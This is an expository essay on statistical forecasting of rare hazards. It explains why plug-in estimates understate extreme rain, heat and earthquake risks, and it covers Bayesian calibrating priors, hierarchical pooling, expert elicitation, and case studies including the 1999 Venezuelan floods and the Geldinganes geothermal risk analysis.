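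Engineers have argued for decades over whether to use the mean seismic hazard or a percentile. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005) argues that the mean is always preferable if a decision requires a single figure, and that it agrees with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Roger Musson took the same side that year in "Against Fractiles" (fractiles are percentiles). Zanetti cites Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer (2005) in support of using percentiles instead. Marzocchi and Montanari quote them as saying that the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is fundamental to how people make decisions from a hazard analysis.

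Bommer's later paper explains what a percentile can add. A regulator has to decide how rare the design shaking should be and how confident to be that the analysis has not underestimated it. Using the mean addresses only the first decision, because the confidence it provides varies from case to case. In the small tree, 60 percent of the weight lies on estimates below the mean. In the Italian example, only 38 percent does, so a planner who used the mean would be relying on a figure lower than the estimates that carry most of the weight.

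Percentiles have weaknesses too. They can jump when a model's weight changes slightly. In the small tree, the 84th percentile is 0.5 percent a year if the fault model has a weight of 17 percent, but 0.2 percent if the weight is 15 percent. The mean falls only from 0.18 to 0.17 percent. The jumps are smaller in larger trees. A percentile can also stay the same when an unlikely model's earthquake rate rises sharply. If the fault model had a weight of 10 percent, doubling its rate would raise the mean from 0.15 to 0.20 percent but leave the 84th percentile unchanged.

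The mean is therefore better for weighing costs against expected losses, while a percentile suits a regulator who wants a stated margin against error in the hazard estimate. Marzocchi and Montanari want scientists to supply the whole distribution and leave the choice to decision-makers. They point out that a 15 percent chance could be the average of models that agree closely or of models that differ widely, and that decision-makers can't tell which from the single figure.

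## Whether ignoring parameter uncertainty understates rare events

Plug-in forecasts of earthquake counts set their upper limits too low, and so do plug-in forecasts of event size. On average, events exceed a plug-in "1 in 200" level more often than once in 200, and for one simple model we can calculate exactly how much more often.

### An exact case

Suppose event sizes follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance that an event exceeds size y is then e^(−λy), and the average size is 1/λ. The record holds n events whose sizes add up to s, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is n/s. To find the level that one event in 200 should exceed, the forecaster solves e^(−λ̂q) = 1/200 and gets

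q = (s/n) × ln 200

which is 5.3 times the average size in the record. The true chance that the next event exceeds this level is e^(−λq), and it varies from record to record because s does. Whatever the value of λ, the product λs has a gamma distribution with shape n and rate 1. For such a quantity, the average of e^(−kλs) is (1 + k)^(−n). Here k is ln 200 / n, so the average chance is

(1 + ln 200 / n)^(−n)

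This is 1.4 percent for ten observations and 0.65 percent for fifty, instead of 0.5 percent. The error grows quickly for rarer events:

| Stated chance | True average chance, 10 observations | True average chance, 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 9.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 154 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 4,700 |

*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* includes a short simulation program that confirms the second row. With ten observations, events predicted to have a 1 percent probability occur about 2.3 percent of the time in the simulation.

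The plug-in level is right on average, because the average of s/n over many records is exactly 1/λ, but errors in the two directions do not cancel in the chance of exceeding it. With ten observations, the estimated average size is typically wrong by about 30 percent. The next event has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding the level if the estimate is 30 percent too low, and a 0.1 percent chance if it is 30 percent too high. These average 1.3 percent, far above the intended 0.5 percent.

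A Bayesian can remove the error with a prior proportional to 1/λ. The posterior is then a gamma distribution with shape n and rate s, and averaging e^(−λy) over it gives

P(Y > y | data) = (1 + y/s)^(−n)

Setting this equal to 1/200 gives the level

q = s × (200^(1/n) − 1)

The same formula as before, now with k = 200^(1/n) − 1, gives the true average chance of exceeding the new level as (1 + k)^(−n), which is exactly 1/200 for every n and every λ. The new level is 7.0 times the average recorded size with ten observations and 5.6 times with fifty.

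This result does not require a prior. The distribution of the ratio Y/s does not depend on λ, so a frequentist prediction limit gives the same level.

### Return levels and the extreme value distribution

Real records of rain or heat are harder to model than this. A common approach is to keep only the largest value of each year and fit the generalised extreme value distribution, or GEV:

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

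G(x) is the probability that the year's maximum stays below x. The location μ sets roughly where the maxima lie, the scale σ how much they vary, and the shape ξ how heavy the upper tail is. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, it is the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit but a fairly light tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. This family is used because of a theorem that, under mild conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a member of the family.

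The T-year return level is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

The name "T-year level" misleads many people. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, point out that the chance of exceeding this level at least once within T years is about 63 percent, so a town that builds to the 200-year level is more likely than not to see a higher value within 200 years.

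Return levels depend heavily on the shape parameter ξ. The 200-year level lies 2.9 scale units above the location parameter if ξ is −0.25, 5.3 if ξ is zero and 11 if ξ is 0.25. Estimates of ξ from a few decades of maxima are seldom more precise than ±0.1 or ±0.2, so a plug-in forecast of a rare extreme treats the least precisely estimated parameter as exact.

### Simulated records of fifty years

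In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) measured the resulting error for twelve distributions. For each, they chose true parameters and generated 5,000 artificial records of 50 values, to imitate 50 years of annual maxima. They fitted the distribution to each record by maximum likelihood and calculated return levels from the fit. They then used the true parameters to calculate the real chance of exceeding each level, and averaged these chances over the records. The table shows the results for the normal distribution and for a GEV with a shape of 0.25.

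| Stated return period | Real return period, normal | Real return period, GEV |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 | 36 |
| 100 years | 74 | 59 |
| 150 years | 106 | 76 |
| 200 years | 135 | 89 |

Simulated values exceeded the GEV's 200-year level 2.24 times as often as they should have. Jewson and colleagues imagine a government with 1,000 flood defences, each designed to fail in one year out of 100. The government would plan for ten failures a year, but it should expect about 17 if the designers used plug-in GEV levels from records like these.

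Two other single estimates, an unbiased estimate of the normal distribution's variance and a popular alternative to maximum likelihood for the GEV, improved the results very slightly. Belzile and Davison found that frequentist fits to all values above a threshold also tend to underestimate the size of extreme events when analysts extrapolate too far. Their improved likelihood methods give wider intervals with more accurate error rates.

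Jewson and colleagues could remove the bias completely, or very nearly, for ten of the twelve distributions. These ten share a symmetry. For example, exactly one combination of shifting and rescaling the data turns any given normal distribution into any other. Models with this symmetry have a prior called the right Haar prior, and Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh proved in 2002 that when forecasts are based on it, events occur exactly as often as stated. For the exponential distribution, this prior is the 1/λ used above. For the normal, Gumbel and logistic distributions, it is 1/σ, with all locations weighted equally.

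The GEV lacks this symmetry, because no change of units alters its shape parameter. There is therefore no right Haar prior for it, and Jewson and colleagues had to proceed by trial and error:

- A prior of 1/σ with all shapes equally weighted did best. Exceedances were slightly rarer than stated in the main test, nearly exact with 100 values, and less accurate with 25.
- Fixing the shape at its maximum likelihood estimate, and averaging only over location and scale, left a large bias.
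- Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for analysts who want to avoid favouring particular values, did worse than the plug-in forecast.

Averaging over a posterior does not guarantee reliable forecasts, since a poor prior can do more harm than ignoring parameter uncertainty. With very short records, even the correct model may not forecast best. When the true shape parameter was close to zero, a Gumbel forecast from 25 values was more reliable than the GEV forecast, although the data came from a GEV.

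Ignoring parameter uncertainty matters less when the record is long. *Empirical Bayes inference for the block maxima method* (2022) proves that the Bayesian forecast of a future maximum approaches the true distribution as the number of maxima grows and each maximum is taken over more observations.

### The 2018 heatwave at De Bilt

Jewson and colleagues applied their priors to 122 years of annual maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands. They let the location rise with the global mean temperature. In the climate of 2022, the plug-in GEV gives the 2018 heatwave, at 29.7 °C, a return period of 90 years. With the best of their priors, the same GEV gives 52 years. A normal distribution, which a standard criterion for comparing models preferred, gives 44 years, and a logistic distribution gives 34. (One passage in the paper exchanges the GEV and logistic figures, but the comments on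 its graph fit this order.)

The fitted GEV has a shape of −0.32 and a scale of 1.66, which caps temperature at 5.2 degrees above the location parameter. A plug-in forecast therefore assigns zero probability to anything hotter. Averaging over the uncertainty in the shape removes this cap, because the data are also consistent with shapes closer to zero.

The drop from 90 to 52 years comes from parameter uncertainty alone, but the spread from 34 to 52 years comes from the choice of model. One heatwave is not enough to tell which figure is right. The evidence for the shorter periods comes from simulations, which assume that the forecaster chose the right family of distributions.

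### Priors chosen for their long-run frequencies

Jewson and colleagues call these priors "calibrating priors", and only the calculation that uses them is Bayesian. The prior 1/λ comes from the form of the model, so it would be the same for rain in Venezuela as for wind in Scotland. It cannot describe anyone's opinion, because the area under it is infinite and it cannot be scaled to a total probability of one. The test of success is frequentist, since it measures how often forecasts are right over repeated records with the parameters held fixed.

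A prior that describes a real population of sites gives a different guarantee, one that holds on average across the population. Suppose the exponential rates at many sites follow a gamma distribution with shape 10, and a forecaster who knows this uses ten observations from each site to set a "1 in 200" level there. Across the population, exactly 0.5 percent of future events will exceed the level set for their site. The frequency is 0.34 percent at a site whose rate equals the population average, but 0.85 percent at a site where events are typically 43 percent larger than at the average-rate site.

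In return, the population prior gives a lower level, so defences cost less. At the site with the average rate, the level is about 6.1 times the true average size, compared with 7.0 for the calibrating prior. An owner of many sites may prefer the population prior, but the residents of one site may want a guarantee that holds there. Jewson and colleagues accept that genuine prior information may improve forecasts, especially for hard-to-estimate parameters such as the shape, but they did not test this.

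### The Venezuelan rain of December 1999

In mid-December 1999, after an unusually wet fortnight, heavy rain on the coast of Venezuela caused landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. On three successive days, the airport at Maiquetía recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 millimetres. The 410.4 millimetres was almost three times the previous daily record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, asked whether anyone could have foreseen such a day from the earlier data.

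Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, list the return periods for 410.4 millimetres that follow from each method when the data exclude the disaster:

| Model | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, annual maxima | 17,600,000 years | 2,170,000 years |
| GEV, annual maxima | 4,280 years | 660 years |
| Daily data, same parameters all year | | 260 years |
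| Daily data, two seasons | | 130 years |

Under the last model, such a day had about a one in three chance of occurring at least once in 50 years, high enough that a planner who saw the figure would probably not have ignored the risk.

Averaging over the parameters divides the return period by about eight in the Gumbel model and by six and a half in the GEV. Replacing the Gumbel with the GEV divides the maximum likelihood return period by about 4,100, so most of the improvement comes from using a better model. But choosing the wrong model can also be described as a parameter error here, because the Gumbel is a GEV with the shape parameter fixed at zero. An analyst who chooses the Gumbel without good reason is ignoring uncertainty about the shape.

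These analyses were made in hindsight. Coles and Pericchi knew that 410 millimetres had fallen when they chose their refinements, and almost any change that made the tail heavier would have looked like an improvement. Sisson and colleagues found the same pattern at Lake Managua in Nicaragua, where the flood from Hurricane Mitch in 1998 has a return period of 916 years under the plug-in GEV and 311 under the Bayesian one. That record also drew interest because a disaster had followed, and researchers do not carry out such studies for places where a heavy-tailed forecast proved needlessly alarming.

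Allowing for parameter uncertainty can produce very high estimates even when the record contains no disaster. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, 35 annual maxima from such a record give a 1,000-year daily rainfall of 312 millimetres with a plug-in Gumbel, 609 with a plug-in GEV and 1,404 with a Bayesian GEV. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that predictions this large may be physically unrealistic, and the researchers concede that designing for them may be unaffordable. The Bayesian figure is high because the data leave the shape parameter very uncertain, and the values that give the heaviest tails dominate the average over possible values.

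Allowing for parameter uncertainty changes the estimates less when the model has more information. *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017) pools data across places, and allowing for parameter uncertainty raises even its 10,000-year levels only slightly. An engineer can also avoid extreme return levels by using the distribution of the largest value over a structure's lifetime. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) notes that parameter uncertainty then matters less, because the centre of that distribution is useful as well as its far tail.

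### Storms of more than one kind

Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, attribute the Venezuelan failure to the model itself. They fitted the usual distribution for values above a high threshold to daily rain from December to April, again without December 1999. With the threshold at the 97th percentile of daily rain, the estimated shape parameter was 0.27 and the return period for 410.4 millimetres was about 600 years. At the 99th percentile, the shape parameter was −0.03 and the return period was about 30 million years. Standard checks found little wrong with either fit, and the absurd return period came from the higher threshold, which theory usually favours.

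Both shapes have a standard error of 0.14, so parameter uncertainty explains part of this gap. If the shape at the higher threshold were one standard error larger and the scale stayed the same, the 30 million years would fall to a few thousand. A Bayesian average would include such shapes and so give the disaster a much higher probability.

Including parameter uncertainty widens the forecast but does not correct a wrong model. Süveges and Davison suggest that the record mixes at least two kinds of storm: a common kind with a light tail, which supplies most of the days above the higher threshold, and a rare kind that occasionally brings enormous amounts of rain. If so, forecasters can learn little about the rare storms from a shape estimated from common ones. A longer record that happened to contain only common storms would narrow the posterior around a light tail, making the Bayesian forecast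 more precise but no more accurate. A prior on the parameters of a model with only one kind of storm cannot fix this problem, so the forecaster needs a model that includes both.

Storms also arrive in clusters. In *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012), Süveges and Davison attribute the failure of standard models to poor treatment of both these clusters and the tail, and fit a mixture of cluster types that varies with the season. A summary in *Dragon-kings* (2012) assigns the 1999 storm to a type with long rainy periods and a heavy tail, and attributes the other large rainfalls to local convection. The distinction matters for damage because the slopes received over 800 millimetres in three days, and a model of single days does not give the probability of that total. However, *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003) repeats the Bayesian analysis for rain accumulated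 over several days and reaches broadly similar conclusions.

Older records contained a more direct warning than any of these models. Belzile and Davison report that a neighbouring station in the mountains recorded 529 millimetres in a day during floods in February 1951. The airport's daily series begins in 1961, so analysts who used only that series had no data from those floods.

### Coverage and width on 93 faults

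Simulations test forecasts on the assumption that the model is correct, and the Venezuela example covers only one disaster. *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* tests forecasts on 93 real fault segments, with one date hidden from each. The model-averaged 95 percent intervals covered 79 of the hidden dates, and the wider Poisson intervals covered 89.

Both sets of forecasts are Bayesian and average over uncertain parameters, so comparing them does not test Bayesian against plug-in methods. The model-averaged forecasts combine five models of the gaps between earthquakes. One is the Poisson process, and the other four allow earthquakes to recur more regularly, as they seem to on most of the faults. Each model's weight depends on an estimate of how well it predicts.

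If the averaged intervals were 95 percent intervals and the segments were independent, the chance of 14 or more misses would be about one in 5,000. Errors in dating the hidden earthquakes may account for some misses, since the gaps between earthquakes are typically uncertain by a quarter of their length. Still, the misses are concentrated where the parameters are least certain. Six were among the 30 segments with only four earthquakes left in the record, where coverage was 80 percent, and seven more were on segments with five or six.

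The researchers still prefer the averaged forecasts, because these had a much smaller mean squared error on 77 of the 93 segments. Mean squared error adds the variance of the forecast to the square of its bias, so a narrow forecast can score well even when it is overconfident. It is a reasonable measure for someone who wants a best guess at the date of the next earthquake. Someone who needs to know how early the earthquake could come should give more weight to coverage. The Poisson intervals are safer for that purpose, although they are wide partly because the Poisson model ignores the regularity of many faults.

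The prior may partly explain the narrow intervals. In the Weibull model, which fitted the largest number of faults best, a larger shape parameter means more regular earthquakes. The researchers gave the shape a very broad prior, which is practically flat over realistic values. The calibrating prior that Jewson and colleagues derive for the Weibull distribution is proportional to one over the shape, so it gives less weight to high regularity. When the data contain only three gaps between earthquakes, a flat prior can make a fault look more regular than it is. The researchers also fitted each fault separately, so the forecast for a fault with four recorded earthquakes did not use information about the regularity of the other 92.

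## Whether experts and other sites improve a local forecast

Four recorded earthquakes are weak evidence of how regularly a fault breaks, but geologists have dated earthquakes on many other faults. A forecaster can use those records directly or ask an expert who knows them. Both sources reduce the average error if the sites are alike and the expert is realistic about what is uncertain. A short local record is seldom enough to check either condition.

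### How much weight the group gets

Let y be a site's own estimate of some quantity, with standard error σ. Suppose the true values at similar sites follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule then gives the pooled estimate

B × μ + (1 − B) × y, with B = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The weight on the group mean, B, is the sampling variance, σ², divided by the sum of σ² and the between-site variance. The group mean therefore gets more weight when the local estimate is noisy or the sites differ little. The variance of the pooled estimate is (1 − B)σ², which is smaller than σ².

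In the six injection experiments that Mignan and colleagues fitted, the b-value has a mean of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. The standard error of a b-value estimated from N quakes is roughly b/√N. Suppose two new sites both give an estimate of 1.5:

| Quakes recorded | Standard error | Weight on the group | Pooled b-value | Share of quakes above magnitude 1 that exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
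| 25 | 0.30 | 50% | 1.25 | 1 in 320 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 1% | 1.495 | 1 in 980 |

Without pooling, the share would be 1 in 1,000 at both sites. Pooling triples the forecast of large quakes at the first site and barely changes it at the second. Forecasters who start an aftershock forecast from regional averages rely on the same idea.

Pooling does not help every site. The pooled estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the local estimate only if the site's true value lies within √(σ² + 2τ²) of the group mean. With a standard error of 0.3, that distance is 0.52. Even if the group model is exactly right, about one site in twelve lies farther from the mean than this, and pooling makes its estimate worse on average.

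### Pooling without a prior

A frequentist may refuse to give the true values a distribution, but can still pool them. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that separate estimates are not the best available when there are three or more quantities to estimate. Their method pulls the estimates towards a fixed point. A variant for four or more sites pulls them towards their own mean ȳ:

ȳ + [1 − (k − 3)σ² / S] × (yᵢ − ȳ)

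Here k is the number of sites, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the estimates from ȳ. If the estimates are independent and normal with the same known standard error, the total expected squared error is lower than for the separate estimates, whatever the true values are.

The term (k − 3)σ² / S takes the place of B. If the true values follow a normal distribution with variance τ², the average of this term is exactly σ² / (σ² + τ²). When σ and τ are equal, a forecaster who knew μ and τ could halve the average squared error. The James–Stein method reduces the error by 25 percent with six sites and by 44 percent with 25 sites.

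Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They used each player's first 45 turns at bat to predict his average for the rest of the season. Pooling cut the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022. But the theorem covers only this total, so pooling can still make the estimate for an unusual player or site worse.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate μ and τ from all the sites, then use them to calculate B. Random-effects models do much the same within a regression. Forecasters can therefore get most of the benefit of pooling, and prove that pooling helps, without putting a prior on the population.

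The full Bayesian version matters most when there are few sites. A simple estimate of τ² is the observed variance of the site estimates minus σ². When σ equals τ, this estimate is zero or negative in 22 percent of cases with six sites, but in only 2 percent with 25. A forecaster who then sets τ to zero gives every site the same value, although the sites differ.

A Bayesian avoids this by averaging over the plausible values of τ, as in the earlier example of a_fb. But with six sites, the result also depends on the prior for τ. Frequentists can also correct for the error in estimating τ.

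### Simulated rain in southern Germany

Few rain gauges have run long enough to show whether a forecast of the 100-year level was right. Rischmuller, Poschlod and Sillmann (2026), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling of intensity-duration-frequency curves using a climate model large ensemble*, instead used 50 simulations of the climate from 1980 to 2019, and treated the resulting 2,000 years of rain as the truth. The true 100-year level is then the 20th highest of the 2,000 annual maxima.

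They chose 25 places in southern Germany and six durations of rainfall, from one hour to 48. From the 2,000 years they drew samples of 30 to 100 years, 100 samples of each size, and fitted six models to each. The simplest fits a separate GEV for every place and duration by L-moments, a method based on weighted averages of the sorted data. The other five link the durations with a curve:

σ(d) = σ₀ (d + θ)^(−η), and μ(d) = μ̃ × σ(d)

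where d is the duration. At each place, four numbers (σ₀, θ, η and μ̃) thus determine the location and scale for all six durations. One of these models uses maximum likelihood, one is Bayesian but treats each place separately, and three are hierarchical.

The models also differ in how they treat the shape parameter. The last column of the table below gives the share of estimates that fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for the true 100-year level. Each range shows how that share varied across sample sizes.

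| Model | Shape parameters | Estimates close to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits by L-moments | One per place and duration | 10–22% |
| Hierarchical | One per place and duration | 10–22% |
| Maximum likelihood, Bayesian and hierarchical | One per place | 17–24% |
| Hierarchical | One per duration, the same everywhere | 27–35% |

The best model pools data across durations and places. With 30 years of data, its relative error for the 100-year level was 8.8 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the separate fits. Its advantage was smaller for the 10-year level, where the separate fits did best once they had 80 years of data.

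The hierarchical model with one shape per place did no better than maximum likelihood, and the one with a shape for every place and duration had the largest errors. The priors are probably the reason. Rischmuller and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the shape between places at 5 instead of estimating it, although realistic shapes lie between about −0.5 and 0.5. If a local estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the formula for B then puts a weight of only 0.1 percent on the group. These models therefore barely pooled the shape, while the best model pooled it completely across places.

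The experiment is strong evidence for sharing a tail shape within a region, but it did not test partial pooling of the shape or compare Bayesian pooling with a frequentist equivalent. Hydrologists have long grouped similar sites in regional frequency analysis, which the researchers mention as an alternative but did not include in the experiment.

A forecaster with only one sample could easily have chosen the wrong model. The Anderson–Darling test, a standard test of fit, rejected the best model most often because flexible models follow the random variation in a short sample more closely. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, ranked the best model first.

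### Volcanoes with short records

Many volcanoes have too few known eruptions for a forecaster to estimate how often large ones occur. *Long-term forecasting of eruption hazards* (Sheldrake, 2014) combines the histories of similar volcanoes in an event tree. The method first estimates parameters for the group, then updates them for each volcano, while allowing for differences among eruptive regimes. It starts without expert judgements but can include them later. Marzocchi and colleagues wanted this kind of grouping for testing volcanic forecasts.

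Passarelli, Sansò and colleagues (2010), in *A New Bayesian Time-Predictable Modeling of Eruption Occurrences and Forecasting*, also use a hierarchical model, but its levels have a different purpose. They model Etna and Kilauea separately, with one level for errors in the measurements, one for the eruptions and one for the parameters. The waiting time r after an eruption of volume v follows

r = c × vᵇ

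If b is zero, the volume has no effect on the wait. If b is positive, a larger eruption leads to a longer wait, because the magma reservoir needs more time to refill.

Passarelli and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to the early eruptions, forecasting the waiting time until the next one, adding that eruption to the data and repeating the process. They report that its probability gain over earlier models, where zero means no improvement, was "appreciably greater than zero", and conclude that it forecasts better than those models.

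We cannot credit the gain to the hierarchy alone, because the model also uses the volume of the last eruption. The priors are another reason for doubt. The researchers fitted the prior for the eruption rate to the recorded waiting times, and took the priors for b and c from their earlier model, which they had applied to Kilauea. If these fits covered the whole record, the priors already contained information about the eruptions the model was supposed to forecast.

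### A site that does not belong

Suppose the b-values in a group of sites average 1.3 and have a standard deviation of only 0.1. A forecaster assigns a new site to the group, but the site lies above a stressed fault and has a b-value of 0.7. One in 25 of its quakes above magnitude 1 will exceed magnitude 3.

If 49 quakes at the site give an estimate of 0.7, the standard error is 0.1 and the group gets half the weight. The pooled b-value is 1.0, which implies that only one quake in 100 exceeds magnitude 3. An attentive forecaster would notice a problem, because the local estimate is more than four standard deviations from what the group predicts.

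If the same estimate comes from four quakes, the group gets 92 percent of the weight and the forecast falls to one in 320, about 13 times too low. The local estimate is then only 1.6 standard deviations from the group's prediction, which is not unusual. Pooling therefore has the most influence when there are few local data, which is also when it is hardest to detect that pooling is a mistake.

A group distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, keeps the estimate for a clearly different site closer to that site's own data. That would help after 49 quakes but not much after four. Until there are enough quakes, the forecaster has to rely on geology to decide which sites belong together.

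The seismologist Art McGarr proposed that the volume of injected water limits the size of the largest induced earthquake, and a compilation of past injections was consistent with this. For 18,000 cubic metres, the limit is magnitude 3.8. *Induced seismicity risk analysis of the hydraulic stimulation of a geothermal well* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 2017 earthquake at Pohang in South Korea cast doubt on the rule. It reached magnitude 5.5, above the expected limit, injured more than 135 people and had an economic impact of about 300 million dollars. The quake mostly released stress that had built up naturally on a fault, so the volume of water was a poor guide to its size.

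### Turning an expert's answers into a prior

Experts can supply knowledge that is missing from any set of comparable records, but few could say what they believe about the shape parameter of a GEV. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Extreme Rainfall Data* (1996), Stuart Coles and Jonathan Tawn therefore asked a hydrologist about the daily rainfall that a site exceeds, on average, once in 10, 100 and 1,000 years.

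Since these levels must increase with the return period, Coles and Tawn asked the hydrologist about the 10-year level and then about the increases from 10 to 100 years and from 100 to 1,000. For each, the hydrologist gave a median and a value with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. They fitted a gamma distribution to each pair of answers. Three return levels determine the three parameters of a GEV, so they could use the formula for return levels to convert these distributions into a joint prior for the location, scale and shape.

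For example, suppose the expert's central answers are 60 millimetres for the 10-year level, 40 more for the 100-year level and another 60 for the 1,000-year level. The only GEV that fits all three levels has a location of about 35, a scale of 9 and a shape of 0.18. The shape depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two increases. If the expert had given equal increases, the shape would have been close to zero.

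An expert's knowledge of a site usually comes from other sites. If a forecaster combines the expert's prior with a pooled analysis of the records from those sites, the model counts that evidence twice. It also counts the local data twice if the expert has already seen them. The interviewer should therefore ask which data the expert has seen, as well as what the expert believes.

### What seismic panels have to do

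For nuclear plants, a single expert interview is not enough. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which told American analysts in the 1990s to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty apart, also designed a procedure for using experts, which engineers call SSHAC. It has four levels, and important sites generally require the third or fourth.

The procedure separates roles that an ordinary committee would mix. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for particular models. Evaluators must judge all the proposals impartially, including those they favour. At Level 3, one team evaluates the evidence and builds the logic tree. At Level 4, several evaluators make their own assessments, and a facilitator combines them. Both levels require workshops on the data, the competing models and the preliminary results. A peer review panel follows the work from the start, and the team must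 document the reasons for its weights.

The panel has to do more than report what its members think. Bommer (2020) notes in *Review of Manuscript NHESS-2019-331*, a referee report on the Icelandic risk analysis described below, that current guidance asks for the "centre, body and range of the technically-defensible interpretations". The original guidance referred to the views of the "informed technical community", a phrase that specialists now find confusing.

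SSHAC makes it harder for one forceful expert to dominate and lets outsiders trace each judgement. It does not require the experts to show that their past probabilities were accurate. A formal panel also does not always settle a dispute. In 2022 an expert panel assessed the largest earthquake that gas extraction could cause at Groningen in the Netherlands, and two years later Bommer and two colleagues argued for revising the result. *Comment on "Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes"* (2025) accepts that the three had good reasons, but calls their timing and authorship "remarkable". It also asks for a clearer account of what an "expert weight" means in practice.

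### Overconfident experts

For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how much more soil a test embankment could carry before it failed. Each engineer gave a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. When the embankment failed, the true value was outside all seven ranges. If the 50 percent estimates had been accurate and the errors independent, the chance of all seven ranges missing would have been less than 1 percent.

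In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found a similar pattern among students who answered general questions. The true answers fell outside the students' 98 percent ranges about 40 percent of the time. Training reduced this rate, but it stayed far above 2 percent.

Professional experts have the same problem. *Expert Elicitation* (2018), by Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke, reviews 33 studies with 320 experts. Each expert gave probabilities for questions in their own field whose answers the analysts knew or later learned. For most experts, a statistical test rejected those probabilities at the 5 percent level. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions.

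An overconfident prior can make a forecaster understate the error in an estimate. Suppose b-values vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.3, but an expert puts it at 0.1. For the site with 25 quakes and a standard error of 0.3, the formula for B gives the expert's prior 90 percent of the weight when it should get half. The estimate is still slightly better on average than the local one, with a typical error of 0.27 compared with 0.30, but the forecaster would report an error of 0.09, a third of the true figure. With the correct standard deviation in the prior, the typical error would be 0.21, and the forecaster would report it correctly.

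### Geldinganes before and after

In October 2019, Reykjavik Energy was about to inject water into a well on Geldinganes, a peninsula inside the city. The rock was hot enough to supply heating, but too little water flowed through it. Broccardo and colleagues submitted a risk analysis on 8 October, about a week before pumping started. Analyses of this kind have become standard over the past decade, according to *Updating induced seismic hazard assessments during hydraulic stimulation experiments in underground laboratories*.

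The analysts used the rate formula from their model of Basel, with parameters from 13 past injections. They gave each injection the same weight because they had no basis for preferring one. The table shows what six of the 13 imply for the planned 18,000 cubic metres, including quakes after the pumps stop.

| Past injection | Expected quakes of magnitude 2 or more | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
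| Soultz, France, 1995 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| Soultz, 1996 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Paradox Valley, Colorado, 1994 | 1.1 | 67% |
| Basel, 2006 | 35 | Nearly 100% |
| Soultz, 2000 | 87 | Nearly 100% |
| Cooper Basin, Australia, 2003 | 139 | Nearly 100% |

The highest count is hundreds of thousands of times the lowest, and the injections at Soultz alone cover most of that range, so a forecaster would have learned little from knowing that Geldinganes resembled Soultz. Averaged over all 13 injections, the chance of at least one quake of magnitude 2 or more is 65 percent. Averaging the counts first, which is the ergodic shortcut, would give 24 expected quakes and make at least one practically certain.

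Engineers had injected at least 1,900 cubic metres into the same well in 2001 and observed no quakes, although the network could detect magnitude 2. A site like Cooper Basin would have been expected to produce about six quakes of that size, with only a 0.25 percent chance of producing none. The analysts did not use this evidence to reweight the 13 injections. Doing so with Bayes' rule would have lowered the average expected count from 24 to about 4.

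The analysts did use the quiet injection of 2001 in a second model, which simulates how water pressure spreads through fractured rock. This model received half the total weight. For the largest quake, the 13 injections gave a 90 percent range from magnitude 0.1 to 4.45, while the simulations gave 1.2 to 3.4. The analysts warned that the simulated range might be too narrow, because it relied on stress measurements without allowing for their errors.

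They then added models of shaking and building damage. Within two kilometres of the well, the median estimate of a person's risk of death was below one in 10 million for the whole project, against a limit of one in a million. The chance of light damage to a typical building was about 0.1 percent, against a limit of 1 percent that the analysts say they "arbitrarily introduced".

The estimates behind these medians varied widely. For shaking with a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded two to five kilometres away, the 10th percentile was about intensity 6 (slight damage) and the 90th was about intensity 11 (devastation). Most of this uncertainty came from the earthquake rate. Using the median also kept the most active past injections from dominating the result, as they would have with a mean. The analysts advised the company to go ahead, but to update the estimates as soon as local data arrived.

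Both referees supported publication. Michas (2019), in an *Interactive comment* on the paper, asked what pattern of quakes would count as anomalous and so require action. Bommer was more critical, objecting that the draft did not explain the weights on its models, lacked information about how many people and buildings were exposed, and did not make clear how the results should affect the decision to start. The published version shows the weights and includes the advice to proceed. But Bommer's report is dated January 2020, more than two months after the pumping ended, so it could not have influenced that decision.

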